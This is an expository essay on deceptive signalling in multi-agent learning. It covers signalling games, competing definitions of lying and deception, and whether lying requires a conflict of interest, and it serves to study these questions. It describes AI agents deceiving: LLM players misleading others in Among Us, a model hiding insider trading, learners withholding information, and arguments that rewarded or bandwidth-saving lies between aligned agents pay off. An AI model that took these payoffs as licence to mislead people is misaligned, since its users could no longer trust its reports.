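# Deceptive signalling and conflicts of interest in multi-agent learning

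## Signalling games, rewards and learning agents

Deceptive signalling is communication that misleads the receiver to the sender's advantage. Biologists look for it in animal calls and mating displays, and economists look for it in hiring and bargaining. In multi-agent learning, the agents are computer programs that act in a shared environment and learn at the same time by trial and error. The learning algorithm adjusts each program to raise a number called its reward. Often the programs can send each other messages. If programmers don't specify what messages to send, the rewards largely determine whether a sender does better by informing the receiver or by misleading it.

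Signalling games give "interest" and "conflict" exact meanings, which lets us test the plausible assumption that a sender lies only when its interests conflict with the receiver's. An agent's interest in such a game is whatever increases its payoff or reward, so even a program without wishes can have interests.

### Sender and receiver

A basic signalling game has two players. The sender observes the state of the world and chooses a message. The receiver sees the message but not the state, and then takes an action. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) writes the state as θ, the message as m and the action as a. The state is random, with probabilities that both players know, and the payoffs are u_S(a, θ) for the sender and u_R(a, θ) for the receiver. The message m appears in neither payoff, so it can affect them only by changing what the receiver does.

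The philosopher David Lewis introduced the model in his 1969 book *Convention* to explain how signs can get their meaning by convention. His example, retold in Planer and Godfrey-Smith's *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (2020), was Paul Revere's lantern code. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston can see whether the British army is coming by land or by sea, and he hangs one lantern for land and two for sea. Revere sees only the lanterns and prepares the defence accordingly. The sexton follows a sender's rule, which maps states to signals, and Revere follows a receiver's rule, which maps signals to acts. Together the two rules form a rule from states to acts, and both men's payoffs depend only on this combined rule.

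Lewis assumed that the two players want nearly the same acts in each state. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, uses the fully cooperative case, in which each state has exactly one correct act. Both players get 1 if the receiver takes that act and 0 otherwise. The signals have no meaning at the start, and any meaning they acquire comes from how the players use them.

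*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calculates the value of a channel in the smallest such game, which has two equally likely states. With no messages, the receiver has to guess, and both players earn 0.5 on average. With two symbols and a code that both players follow, they earn 1.

### Cheap talk

Hanging a lantern takes almost no effort, and the sexton can hang the wrong number. Economists call such messages cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication. Costless means that the choice of message doesn't directly change anyone's payoff. By contrast, a costly signal such as a university degree can be informative because it is harder for some people to get than for others. Nonbinding means that a message commits nobody to anything, and nonverifiable means that the receiver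 can't check it. The receiver also doesn't commit in advance to a response.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the example of a job applicant, Sally, to show why a listener might believe a message that has no direct effect on the sender's payoff. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer does not know, and has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill. If Sally has high ability, the demanding job gives her 2 and the employer 1. If she has low ability, the undemanding job gives her 1 and the employer 3. The wrong job gives both of them 0. The employer can believe what Sally says about her ability because their payoffs are aligned, and a false report would put her in a job where she too gets 0.

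Messages can also be about what the sender will do next rather than about a state of the world. In Farrell's article, firms decide whether to enter a market with room for only one of them, and announcing their plans beforehand helps them avoid all entering or all staying out. Planer and Godfrey-Smith call this act-act coordination, and they call the kind in the lantern example act-state coordination. The difference matters for honesty because a report about the state is true or false when the sender makes it, whereas a plan can be announced sincerely and never carried out.

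### Shared, mixed and opposed interests

In a common-interest game, also called fully cooperative, all agents receive the same reward, or at least rank all outcomes the same way. Sally and her employer receive different rewards but agree about which job is better in each state, so their game is common-interest in the second sense. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is always the other's equal loss. Mixed-motive games are all those in between, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. They include most situations of practical interest.

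*Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) gives an exact way to compare the sender's and receiver's interests in a signalling game, based on how each ranks the receiver's possible actions in each state. With complete common interest, the two rankings are the same in every state. With complete conflict, they are reversed in every state.

Ranking the actions in opposite orders is a weaker condition for a sender and receiver than playing a zero-sum game. In one state of an example that Godfrey-Smith and Martínez construct, three actions give the sender 6, 5 and 0 and the receiver 0, 5 and 6. The two disagree about every pair of actions, but the middle action is nearly as good for each of them as their favourite, and it gives a combined payoff of 10 rather than 6. In a constant-sum game, the combined payoff would be the same whatever the receiver did. (A constant-sum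 game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one, because adding a fixed amount to an agent's payoffs changes none of its choices.) "Opposed interests" can refer to either condition, so claims about communication under conflict may hold for one and fail for the other.

### Equilibrium, separating, pooling and babbling

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The lantern code is an equilibrium. If the sexton swapped his signals while Revere kept reading them the old way, the defence would go to the wrong place and both men would lose. For games with messages, economists usually require a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which the receiver must also update its probabilities for the states by Bayes' rule, given the sender's strategy, after each message the sender actually uses.

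The reversed code, with two lanterns for land, is an equally good equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin point out that Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, or even "my ability is low" when it is high, as long as the employer understands her that way. A message is false only relative to a code, so a lie needs a message with an established meaning.

All these codes are separating, meaning that the sender uses different messages in different states and the receiver can work out the state. A pooling sender uses the same message in every state, so the receiver learns nothing from it. Games with more than two states also allow intermediate cases. In one of Skyrms's three-state examples, the sender uses one signal for state 1 and another for both states 2 and 3, and the receiver responds as well as it can with that information.

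Babbling means sending messages that carry no information about the state, so that the receiver ignores them. A pooling sender babbles, and so does one that picks its messages at random. Babbling is an equilibrium in any cheap-talk game, even when both agents would benefit from communicating. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender loses nothing by sending noise, and if the sender sends noise, the receiver loses nothing by ignoring it. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd for people who share a language, since people start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to mislead them. Learning agents that begin without a language have no usual meaning to start from, so babbling is a real possibility for them.

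### How agents learn what to send

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it observes, and its message policy is the part that chooses messages. *Independent* reinforcement learners each adjust their own policy to their own reward, without access to the internal workings of the others. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the simplest version, which uses urns. The sender has one urn for each state, holding one ball for each message, and the receiver has one urn for each message, holding one ball for each act. With two messages and two acts, if the state is 0, the sender happens to draw message 1 and the receiver happens to draw the correct act, both earn 1. Each then puts its ball back and adds another of the same kind. The sender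 now picks message 1 in state 0 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, and the receiver picks that act after message 1 with probability 2/3. Message 1 had no meaning before this round, but over many rounds such chance successes can produce a shared code, even though neither learner represents the other's policy.

Neural networks learn in much the same way, with adjustable weights in place of balls. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, give RIAL, a 2016 method, as the standard example. Its agents exchange discrete symbols, learn only from task reward, and treat each other as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán notes that this last simplification is exact only while the other agents keep their policies fixed. When all the agents are learning, the receiver's response to a symbol may change before the sender tries that symbol again.

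Even agents with identical payoffs may fail to develop a code. Skyrms reviews results for the replicator dynamics, equations in which strategies with above-average payoffs become more common, and which also describe a limiting case of reinforcement learning. With two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a perfect code. If one state is much more likely than the other, some starting points lead to a receiver that always takes the act suited to the likely state, whatever the sender signals. An unused channel is therefore poor evidence that the agents' interests conflict.

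When agents train on one shared reward, each receives the same number, computed from how the whole group did, which makes the problem a common-interest game whatever the task. The agents may still learn independently, as the two urn-learners do. They are more closely joined in DIAL, the companion method to RIAL, where error signals pass from the receiver's network back into the sender's. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that the agents then amount to a single large network. With a shared reward, an agent can infer little about its own contribution from the team's score. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that most research in this area adds some estimate of each agent's contribution, although on a set of StarCraft video-game benchmarks, independent learners with shared network parameters did as well on the team reward alone.

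In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) compared team rewards with individual rewards. They gave each of four copies of a small language model a private number, and the group succeeded if any copy submitted the complete sorted list. When all four received the team's reward, groups succeeded on 93% of test problems. When each copy was rewarded only for its own correct list, groups succeeded on 13%. A copy rewarded this way gains nothing by sending its number, since that helps only its teammates. Over training, more and more of the copies with individual rewards waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, until many never sent them at all. In a second task, agents searched for an exit that any of them could find alone, and the two kinds of reward worked about equally well.

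Jha and colleagues made one training run per condition, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the gap is very large and how it arose can be seen in the training records. The experiment isolates the effect of the reward, since the model, the task and the message channel were the same in both conditions. It does not test how codes arise, because language models can use English from the start.

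### The advice game

A game with two states and two actions is enough to study honesty in this setting. A receiver must accept or decline an offer, which is Good with probability 0.4 and Bad with probability 0.6. Only the sender knows which it is, and it sends the message "Good" or "Bad" as cheap talk. The payoffs are as follows, with the sender's first.

| State | Probability | Receiver accepts | Receiver declines |
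|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bad | 0.6 | k, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the messages carry no information, accepting earns the receiver 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2 on average. It does better to decline every offer, which gives both agents 0. If the receiver knew the state, it would accept only Good offers, and each agent would average 0.4.

The sender earns k when the receiver accepts a Bad offer, and k is the only payoff that is not fixed. If k is negative, the two agents' interests align, since both lose when the receiver accepts a Bad offer. At k = −1 their rewards are identical, as in Lewis's game. If k is positive, their interests conflict when the offer is Bad but still align when it is Good, so the game is mixed-motive.

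## What counts as lying, deception and manipulation

If k is positive in the advice game, a sender can earn k by saying "Good" about a Bad offer. The statement is false, it makes the receiver more confident in something untrue, and the receiver loses 1 by accepting. These three things often occur together, but each can occur without the others. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, therefore separates lying, which concerns what the sender says, from deception, which concerns what the receiver then believes, and from damage, which concerns what the receiver loses.

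### False statements, misleading truths and silence

In Sobel's model, the accepted meaning of a message is a set of states. The message is a lie if the true state is outside that set, true if the state is inside it, and the whole truth if the true state is the only one in it. For example, "The offer is Good or Bad" is always true but never the whole truth, because its set contains both states.

This definition does not depend on the sender's intentions, although some philosophers say that a liar must intend to deceive. Sobel cites a 1981 experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay on how people use the word "lie". Their eight stories varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three features affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most.

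Some lies mislead nobody, such as a seller's exaggerations when buyers expect them and discount them correctly. True statements, however, can mislead. Suppose the sender in the advice game can say "I inspected this offer", which is true of every offer. Out of 1,000 offers, it says this about 300 of the 400 Good ones and 150 of the 600 Bad ones, and it describes the rest correctly. Two thirds of the offers that come with this message are Good, so a receiver that hears it does best to accept. The receiver then loses 1 on each of the 150 Bad offers, even though every message it heard was true.

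A count of false statements can miss most of the deception in a conversation. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 games of *Among Us* in which Llama 3.2, a language model from 2024, played every role. In the game, hidden impostors try to stop the other players from voting them out. The deceptive speech was mostly vague or hedged, and outright falsehoods were rare.

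A sender can also withhold information, leaving the receiver no better informed than before. A babbling sender withholds everything. Philosophers disagree about whether withholding is deception. Fallis and Lewis write in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that most don't count "keeping someone in the dark" as deception, because it doesn't make the other person's beliefs worse.

Bluffing usually works through actions rather than statements that could be false, as when a poker player with a poor hand bets heavily. Sobel calls behaviour a bluff if it deceives the receiver and the sender would have acted differently had the receiver known the state. Cheap talk can't meet the second condition, because it has no effect on a receiver that already knows the state.

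A promise concerns a future action, so it can't be compared with a present state. Sobel suggests letting the accepted meanings of messages refer to outcomes instead. An agent then lies about its plan if it announces one action when its policy is already set to take another. If it announces its real plan and later changes it, it breaks a promise but hasn't lied. In promise games, where language model agents announce an action before choosing one, researchers can observe a broken promise more easily than the agent's original plan.

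### Three definitions of deception

Skyrms wanted a definition of deception that would cover even signalling between bacteria, so the one he gave in a 2010 book, which Fallis and Lewis quote in full, does not mention beliefs or intentions. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender sends misinformation systematically and it "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver". Skyrms measures both the benefit and the expense against what each player would have got if the receiver had known the state. According to the essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, the sender has to benefit because otherwise the definition would include signals that merely happen to mislead on one occasion.

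Sobel compares a message with the other messages the sender could have sent. With two states, a message is deceptive if a different one would have led the receiver to give the true state a higher probability. With more states, let μ(· | m) be the receiver's probabilities after message m. Then m is deceptive in state θ if there is another message n such that

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ,

where p is less than 1, ρ is a set of probabilities that gives θ no chance at all, and n leaves θ some chance. In other words, the receiver's beliefs after m are its beliefs after n, diluted with beliefs that are certainly wrong. Payoffs do not appear in the formula. A doctor who hides a terminal diagnosis to spare a patient can therefore count as deceiving the patient, even if the patient is better off.

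Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues put intention back in a 2023 paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, but they define it by behaviour. They use structural causal games, which are diagrams with arrows showing how states, decisions and payoffs affect one another. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

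1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. S does not believe the proposition.

An agent believes a proposition, in this sense, if it acts as it would had it observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false. Applying this definition doesn't require access to the agent's internal workings. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) points out that S can meet the conditions for deception with true statements or strategic omissions as well as with lies.

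In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) test whether an agent intends an outcome by asking whether it would still want to act if that outcome were going to happen anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but would still want to if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Similarly, a sender that says "Good" about a Bad offer intends the receiver to accept, because it would have no reason to prefer "Good" if the receiver were certain to accept even after hearing "Bad". Ward's definition of deception requires only that the sender intend the receiver's decision, while the traditional philosophical definition requires it to intend the false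 belief.

### The same cases under each definition

The table applies the definitions to six cases. In the first four, the sender gains when the receiver accepts a Bad offer.

| Case | False statement? | Skyrms | Sobel | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sender says "Good" about a third of the Bad offers, and the receiver accepts | Yes | Deception | Deception | Deception |
| The sender says "I inspected this offer" about a Bad offer, and the receiver accepts | No | Deception | Deception | Deception |
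| The sender says "Good" about every offer, and the receiver ignores it | Yes, when the offer is Bad | No | No | No |
| Most offers are Good, and the sender stays silent about a Bad one | No | No | Deception | Deception |
| A weak army defends its position as if it were strong | No | No | Deception | Deception |
| The sender says "Good" about a Bad offer by mistake, and both agents lose | Yes | No | Deception | No |

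In the case of silence, 60% of offers are Good rather than 40%, so an uninformed receiver accepts. The sender stays silent about half the offers of each kind and describes the others correctly. Silence therefore leaves the probability of a Bad offer at 40% and carries no misinformation in Skyrms's sense. But when the offer is Bad, the sender could have said so and been believed, so its silence is deceptive by Sobel's standard. It also meets Ward's conditions, because the receiver accepts as if it had seen a Good offer, and the sender stays silent to get the receiver to accept.

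The army comes from a game that Sahbane and colleagues work through. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and either defends or retreats. It gets 2 if the other side does not attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The other side wants to attack only a weak signaller. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the other side attacks only if it sees a retreat. By defending, a weak signaller gives up 1 to avoid losing 2. Since strong and weak signallers both defend, seeing a defence leaves the probability of strength at 0.9, so Skyrms's definition does not apply. But a retreat would have revealed the weakness, and if the other side already knew of it, the weak signaller would rather retreat. The weak signaller's defence is therefore a bluff under Sobel's definition.

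In the last case k is −1, so the two agents have identical rewards. While trying out messages during training, the sender sends "Good" for 60 of the 600 Bad offers. Each time, the receiver accepts and both lose 1. Sobel's formula covers these messages because it leaves out the sender's payoff. Skyrms's definition excludes them because the sender gains nothing. They also fail Ward's test of intention, since the sender would have done better with an honest report.

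When there are three or more states, Skyrms's definition can count true information as misinformation, which Fallis and Lewis show with a shell game. A ball is equally likely to be under any of three cups. A player lifts the third cup and finds nothing, so the probability for each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two cups is also empty, and raising the probability of that false location is enough for misinformation by Skyrms's definition. Fallis and Lewis would call a signal misleading only if it makes the probabilities less accurate as a whole.

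They also object to how Skyrms measures the sender's benefit. In one of their examples, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, while it would have earned 0 if the receiver were fully informed. Skyrms counts this as a benefit, but the sender could have earned 12 with another signal, and its average reward in that state is 4.5. A learner that repeats signals with above-average rewards would send the misleading one less and less often. For learning agents, the better test of whether a signal misleads by accident is whether the rewards reinforce it.

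The weakness of Ward's definition is that it treats belief as all or nothing. In another example from Fallis and Lewis, a signal lowers the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 2/9, and the receiver responds with a compromise action that it would never choose if it knew the state. Skyrms's and Sobel's definitions both count this as deception. But by Ward's behavioural test, the receiver doesn't believe the wrong state is true, because it doesn't act as though it had observed that state.

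Language model researchers also disagree about whether deception requires intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) drops the requirement and counts signals that produce false beliefs and benefit the system. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) keeps it, defining deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows why a single output can't establish whether a model is deceptive. Suppose one coin toss determines whether a program trades on inside information, and another determines whether it admits to it. A quarter of the time the program will trade and hide the fact, although nothing in it connects the two choices. Shkolnikov proposes checking whether a model favours a false report more when the falsehood benefits it. A model that traded can protect its gains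 by denying it, while a model that did not trade gains nothing by falsely confessing.

For learning agents, it seems best to define deception as requiring a benefit to the sender but not a loss to the receiver. Fallis and Lewis argue that the receiver's loss does not help explain why a sender keeps misleading it, and that requiring a loss would rule out white lies. It still matters whether the receiver's beliefs are compared with what it knew beforehand or with what it would have learned from another message, as the examples of the silent sender and the weak army show.

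### What a learned signal means

The word "good" had an English meaning before the advice game began. Researchers can also assign meanings to messages. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) labels both the states and the messages 0 and 1, and calls a message honest if it equals the state. But if agents develop their own code in training, nobody has assigned the symbols meanings. The agents could have used other symbols just as well, as with the reversed lantern code, so a fixed dictionary could classify the same behaviour as honest or dishonest depending on which symbols they happened to adopt.

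The alternative is to infer a symbol's meaning from how the sender uses it. The invented numbers below show a sender's use of symbol A at three points in training, each time over 400 Good and 600 Bad offers.

| Point in training | A when Good | A when Bad | Share of offers with A that are Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 360 of 400 (90%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 86% |
| Middle | 360 of 400 (90%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 50% |
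| Late | 360 of 400 (90%) | 540 of 600 (90%) | 40% |

Early in training, A means something close to "Good". If the sender uses it for a Bad offer, the receiver's estimate of the probability that the offer is Bad falls from 60% to 14%, so it makes sense to call the signal false. By the middle of training, A lowers that estimate only to 50%, and the receiver gains nothing on average by accepting. Late in training, the sender uses A equally often in both states, so the receiver learns nothing from it and the estimate stays at 60%. By using A for more and more Bad offers, the sender has removed the meaning that made it useful. A Bad offer can no longer contradict A, so sending A can't be a lie.

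The choice of period therefore matters. A receiver that learned from the early frequencies may keep accepting for a while after they change, and A can still mislead it during that time.

Fallis and Lewis describe the same problem in fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. When the mimicry was new, the signal made a mate seem much more likely than a predator. At equilibrium, the males' responses have adjusted to how often predators send the signal, and it raises the probabilities of a mate and a predator in proportion. Skyrms still calls this deception, but Fallis and Lewis accept the awkward conclusion that the signal isn't deceptive at equilibrium because it no longer misleads.

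### Manipulation in both directions

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, draw on research into animal signals to distinguish communication from manipulation. In their terms, agents communicate only if both gain from the exchange. If information passes between them and one agent ends up worse off than it would have been without messages, the other has manipulated it.

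In the familiar kind of deception, a sender exploits a receiver. In the advice game with k = 1, this happens when a receiver has learned to trust the word "Good" and the sender now says it about every offer. Until the receiver adapts, it accepts everything and averages −0.2, while the sender averages 1. Without messages, both would have got 0. A receiver that always responds as well as possible to the sender's current behaviour can't be exploited this way, because it could ignore the messages.

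A receiver can also exploit a sender by reading information that the sender would do better to hide. In the version with 60% Good offers, again with k = 1, a receiver without messages accepts everything, which gives the sender 1 and the receiver 0.2 on average. If the sender's choice of symbols happens to vary with the state, the receiver can learn the pattern and decline the Bad offers. Both then average 0.6, so the receiver has gained 0.4 and the sender has lost 0.4, although nobody has lied. Noukhovitch and colleagues found receivers of this kind in a game where the sender and receiver want different points on a circle.

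A sender can protect itself by revealing nothing. Noukhovitch and colleagues also trained two agents to divide a set of items. Without messages, the agent that moved first took most of the items. When the researchers let each agent choose which parts of its proposals to reveal, the first mover learned to hide every part.

### Measuring communication

To check whether agents have learned to communicate, researchers often measure how much information the messages carry. They also measure causal influence, which is how much a change in the message changes the receiver's action. Neither measure shows who benefits. The table compares the two versions of the advice game with k = 1 when the messages reveal the state completely.

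| | 40% of offers Good | 60% of offers Good |
|---|---|---|
| Information in each message | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Sender's average reward without messages | 0 | 1 |
| Sender's average reward with messages | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Receiver's average reward without messages | 0 | 0.2 |
| Receiver's average reward with messages | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The messages carry the same amount of information in both versions, and in both the receiver accepts after one message and declines after the other. But both agents gain when 40% of offers are Good, and the sender loses when 60% are. Adding the two rewards together doesn't solve the problem either. With 40% Good offers, the total is 0.8 both when the sender reports honestly and when it says "Good" about every offer to a trusting receiver. In the second case, the sender gets 1 and the receiver gets −0.2.

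Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore add to the existing measures the condition that each agent must do better than it would without communication. This rules out cases where either the receiver or the sender is exploited. They also suggest choosing the training setting with the lowest sum of the two agents' squared losses, which favours a more even split. Losses of 30 and 90 have the same sum as losses of 60 and 60, but their squares add up to 9,000 rather than 7,200. They call this a heuristic, and the setting it selects can still be manipulative.

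One objection to the condition that both agents benefit is that they can benefit on average even when many messages are deceptive. The earlier sender says "Good" about all the Good offers and a third of the Bad ones. With k = 1 and 40% Good offers, it averages 0.6 and the receiver averages 0.2. Both do better than the 0 they would get without messages, so the exchange counts as communication. But a third of the "Good" messages are false, and each of those lowers the receiver's payoff by 1. Honest reports would double the receiver's average to 0.4.

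Sobel's concept of damage covers these cases, because a message is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision in that particular state. Every false "Good" is therefore damaging. The comparison with no messages is still useful for deciding whether the receiver should listen at all. Even if the receiver knows that a third of this sender's "Good" messages are false, it does better to accept after all of them than to ignore them.

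## Does lying require a conflict of interest?

In the advice game, the sender has a motive to lie only when k is positive, which is also when its interests conflict with the receiver's. One can prove a version of the claim that agents in general lie only when their interests conflict, but the proof needs several premises besides shared interests, and some of those premises fail quite often.

### The argument

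The premises are these:

1. In every state, the sender and the receiver rank the receiver's actions in the same order.
2. The receiver takes the action that is best for it, given its beliefs.
3. Messages carry no reward of their own.
4. No third party is affected by the message.
5. The sender knows the state.

Under these premises, a sender can't gain by making an accurate belief less accurate. Suppose the state is θ and the receiver is certain of it. The receiver then takes an action a* that gives it the highest payoff possible in θ. Because both agents rank the actions alike, a* also gives the sender its highest payoff in θ. Another message might change the receiver's belief and lead it to some other action a′, but then

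u_S(a′, θ) ≤ u_S(a*, θ).

The message can't make up for this by directly rewarding the sender or by changing what anyone else does. The sender also knows that the state is θ, so it has no reason to expect more from a′ than from a*.

In the advice game with k = −1, let p be the probability the receiver assigns to the offer being Good. Its expected payoff from accepting is p − (1 − p), so it accepts if p is above 1/2. Suppose the offer is Bad and the receiver knows it, so p = 0 and both agents get 0. Raising p to 0.4 changes nothing, because the receiver still declines. Raising it to 0.6 makes the receiver accept, and both agents lose 1. If the offer is Good, lowering p from 1 either changes nothing or reduces both agents' payoffs by 1.

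The word "accurate" matters in this result, because making a partly wrong belief more wrong can lead to a better action. Suppose a robot is searching for a person and has time to search only one of two corridors. Rooms 1 and 2 are in the left corridor, and room 3 is in the right. The person is in room 1, but the robot assigns probabilities of 35%, 5% and 60% to rooms 1, 2 and 3, so it is about to go right. Its teammate has the same reward and knows where the person is, but their radio has codes only for rooms 2 and 3. If the teammate sends the code for room 2, the robot goes left and finds the person. Both agents gain, even though the message was false and reduced the robot's probability for the true room from 35% to zero.

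Sobel proves a related result that doesn't require a fully informed receiver. When both agents have the same payoffs, no message sent in equilibrium damages the receiver. If another message would have led the receiver to a better action, the sender would have sent it, because that action would have been better for the sender too. Deception can still occur, but it can't affect payoffs. For instance, a sender might describe an excellent offer as "Good". The receiver underestimates the offer but accepts it anyway.

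### Unequal rewards and conflicting rewards

Two agents can have very different rewards and still rank the actions in the same order. If k = −1, doubling all the sender's payoffs gives it 2 when the receiver accepts a Good offer and −2 when the receiver accepts a Bad one. The sender still does best when the receiver accepts only Good offers. Even a sender with k = −0.01, which loses very little when the receiver accepts a Bad offer, gains nothing by lying.

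Garrido-Merchán writes that players in the two-state matching game gain from communication only because their payoffs coincide. This condition is stricter than necessary. Sally, the job applicant with high or low ability, has different payoffs from her employer but still has no reason to misreport her ability.

Farrell and Rabin give Sally a reason to lie by changing one number. In their second version, the demanding job pays better, so if her ability is low she gets 2 from it and still gets 1 from the undemanding job. She now wants the employer to think her ability is high whether or not it is. The employer's payoffs don't change, and neither do Sally's when her ability is high. Her motive to lie comes from the low-ability case, where she and the employer now rank the two jobs in opposite orders.

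The sizes of the rewards do matter if the sender is unsure of the state. Suppose the sender gets 3 when the receiver accepts a Good offer and loses 1 when it accepts a Bad one, while the receiver still gets 1 or −1. The two agree about what to do in each state. But if the sender inspects an offer and learns nothing, the probability that it is Good stays at 0.4. Accepting is then worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 = 0.6 to the sender and −0.2 to the receiver, so the sender would gain by claiming that the inspection showed the offer to be Good. The two disagree about which risks to take, and comparing their rankings state by state doesn't reveal this conflict. Doubling all of one agent's payoffs can't create such a conflict, because it doubles the average payoff of every action and so leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

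### Lies between agents that agree

A receiver may respond badly to the truth. For example, a warehouse robot with little training on fires might drive too fast and crash when it receives the signal "fire", giving both it and the sender a reward of -1. When it receives "drill", it drives out safely and both get 1. In a real fire, the sender therefore gets 2 more by sending "drill". The two agents get the same reward in every outcome, so lying doesn't require conflicting interests. The proof doesn't apply here because the robot doesn't take the best action when its belief is accurate.

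Something similar may happen among pied babblers, a bird species discussed in *Altruistic Deception* (Birch, 2019). Adults make a purring call that fledglings have learned to associate with food. After an alarm call, adults also purr when there is no food, and the fledglings follow them away from the predator. Birch argues that such deception requires the sender to know more than the receiver about both the state and how best to serve the receiver's interests. He suggests that this is why it seems so rare in non-human animals.

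Many biologists would not call the babblers' purring deceptive. Birch quotes a 2003 definition by John Maynard Smith and David Harper that, like Skyrms's, requires the sender to benefit "at the receiver's expense". This makes it much easier to defend the claim that deception requires a conflict of interest, but only by excluding cases like this one. Under Birch's own definition, deception depends instead on whether the sender exploits a response that is useful in a different kind of situation, as the babblers exploit the response to food.

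The truth can also hurt people without changing what they do. Birch gives the example of telling a student that their essay isn't the worst in the class when it is. The student's welfare depends directly on what they believe, whereas the proof assumes that messages matter only through the receiver's action.

Good intentions don't guarantee that interests agree, however. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) discusses two common reasons for deception between doctors and patients: hiding mistakes and softening bad news. A doctor who hides a mistake to avoid legal trouble has an ordinary conflict of interest with the patient. A doctor who hides bad news may believe that hearing it would slow the patient's recovery. But if the patient would rather know and recover more slowly, the two rank the outcomes differently, so their interests conflict even though the doctor means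 well.

#### Receivers that discount messages

Suppose the state is a number x between 0 and 1, the receiver chooses a number y, and both agents lose (y − x)². The receiver has learned to multiply every reported number by 0.8. If x is 0.6, an honest report makes it choose 0.48, and both lose 0.0144. If the sender reports 0.75 instead, the receiver chooses 0.6 and neither loses anything.

The report of 0.75 is false by the ordinary meaning of the number, so it is a lie if the sender knows that x is 0.6. But it isn't deception, because it makes the receiver's belief more accurate. This example shows that false statements don't require a conflict of interest, but it doesn't contradict the proof. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) found in *The Algorithmic Advantage* that reinforcement learners can end up exaggerating for a similar reason when the sender and receiver have aligned preferences.

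#### Rewards for the message itself

A programmer might reward a sender for giving good news, perhaps because users like to hear it. Suppose k = −1 and the sender gets an extra 1.5 whenever it says "Good". If it says this about a Bad offer and the receiver believes it, the sender gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 rather than 0, while the receiver loses 1. Both agents still prefer that the receiver decline, but the sender prefers a false "Good" followed by acceptance to an honest "Bad" followed by refusal, and the receiver prefers the reverse. The bonus has therefore created a conflict over the message, which we would miss if we compared only the agents' preferences about the receiver's action.

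If both agents receive the bonus, even this conflict disappears, but false messages can still increase both agents' payoffs. Suppose each gets an extra 0.5 whenever the sender says "Good". With honest messages, each averages 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. If they reverse the code, so that the sender calls Good offers "Bad" and Bad offers "Good", and the receiver accepts only after "Bad", each averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The average rises because Bad offers are more common, so the sender says "Good" more often. Every message is false in English, but the receiver is never misled. Sobel similarly notes that the best equilibrium for two agents with identical preferences need not be honest.

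Saving time and bandwidth can have the same effect as a bonus. Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe a search-and-rescue team in a building damaged by an earthquake. One member takes a long detour because rubble blocks the direct route in several places, and a teammate asks why. A true explanation has to mention every blockage, but falsely saying that a certain door is blocked is enough to explain the detour. If sending each fact reduces the team's reward by 0.1 and the true explanation takes three facts, the lie saves 0.2. Neither member loses anything unless the teammate later needs that door. This is a counterexample to the claim that lying requires a conflict of interest, since the teammates want the same thing and the lie leaves one of them with a false belief.

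Most of the 147 people who judged this and similar cases in their survey clearly approved or disapproved of such lies. About 60% approved of the white lie about the door when the teammate was a robot. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, a majority still approved only if the teammate was a robot. One possible reason is that participants doubted whether a human teammate would agree that the saving was worth it.

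Direct rewards for messages can also discourage lying, depending on which messages they favour. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models a sender that is penalised more for larger lies, so telling the truth always carries the smallest penalty.

#### Outsiders and honest errors

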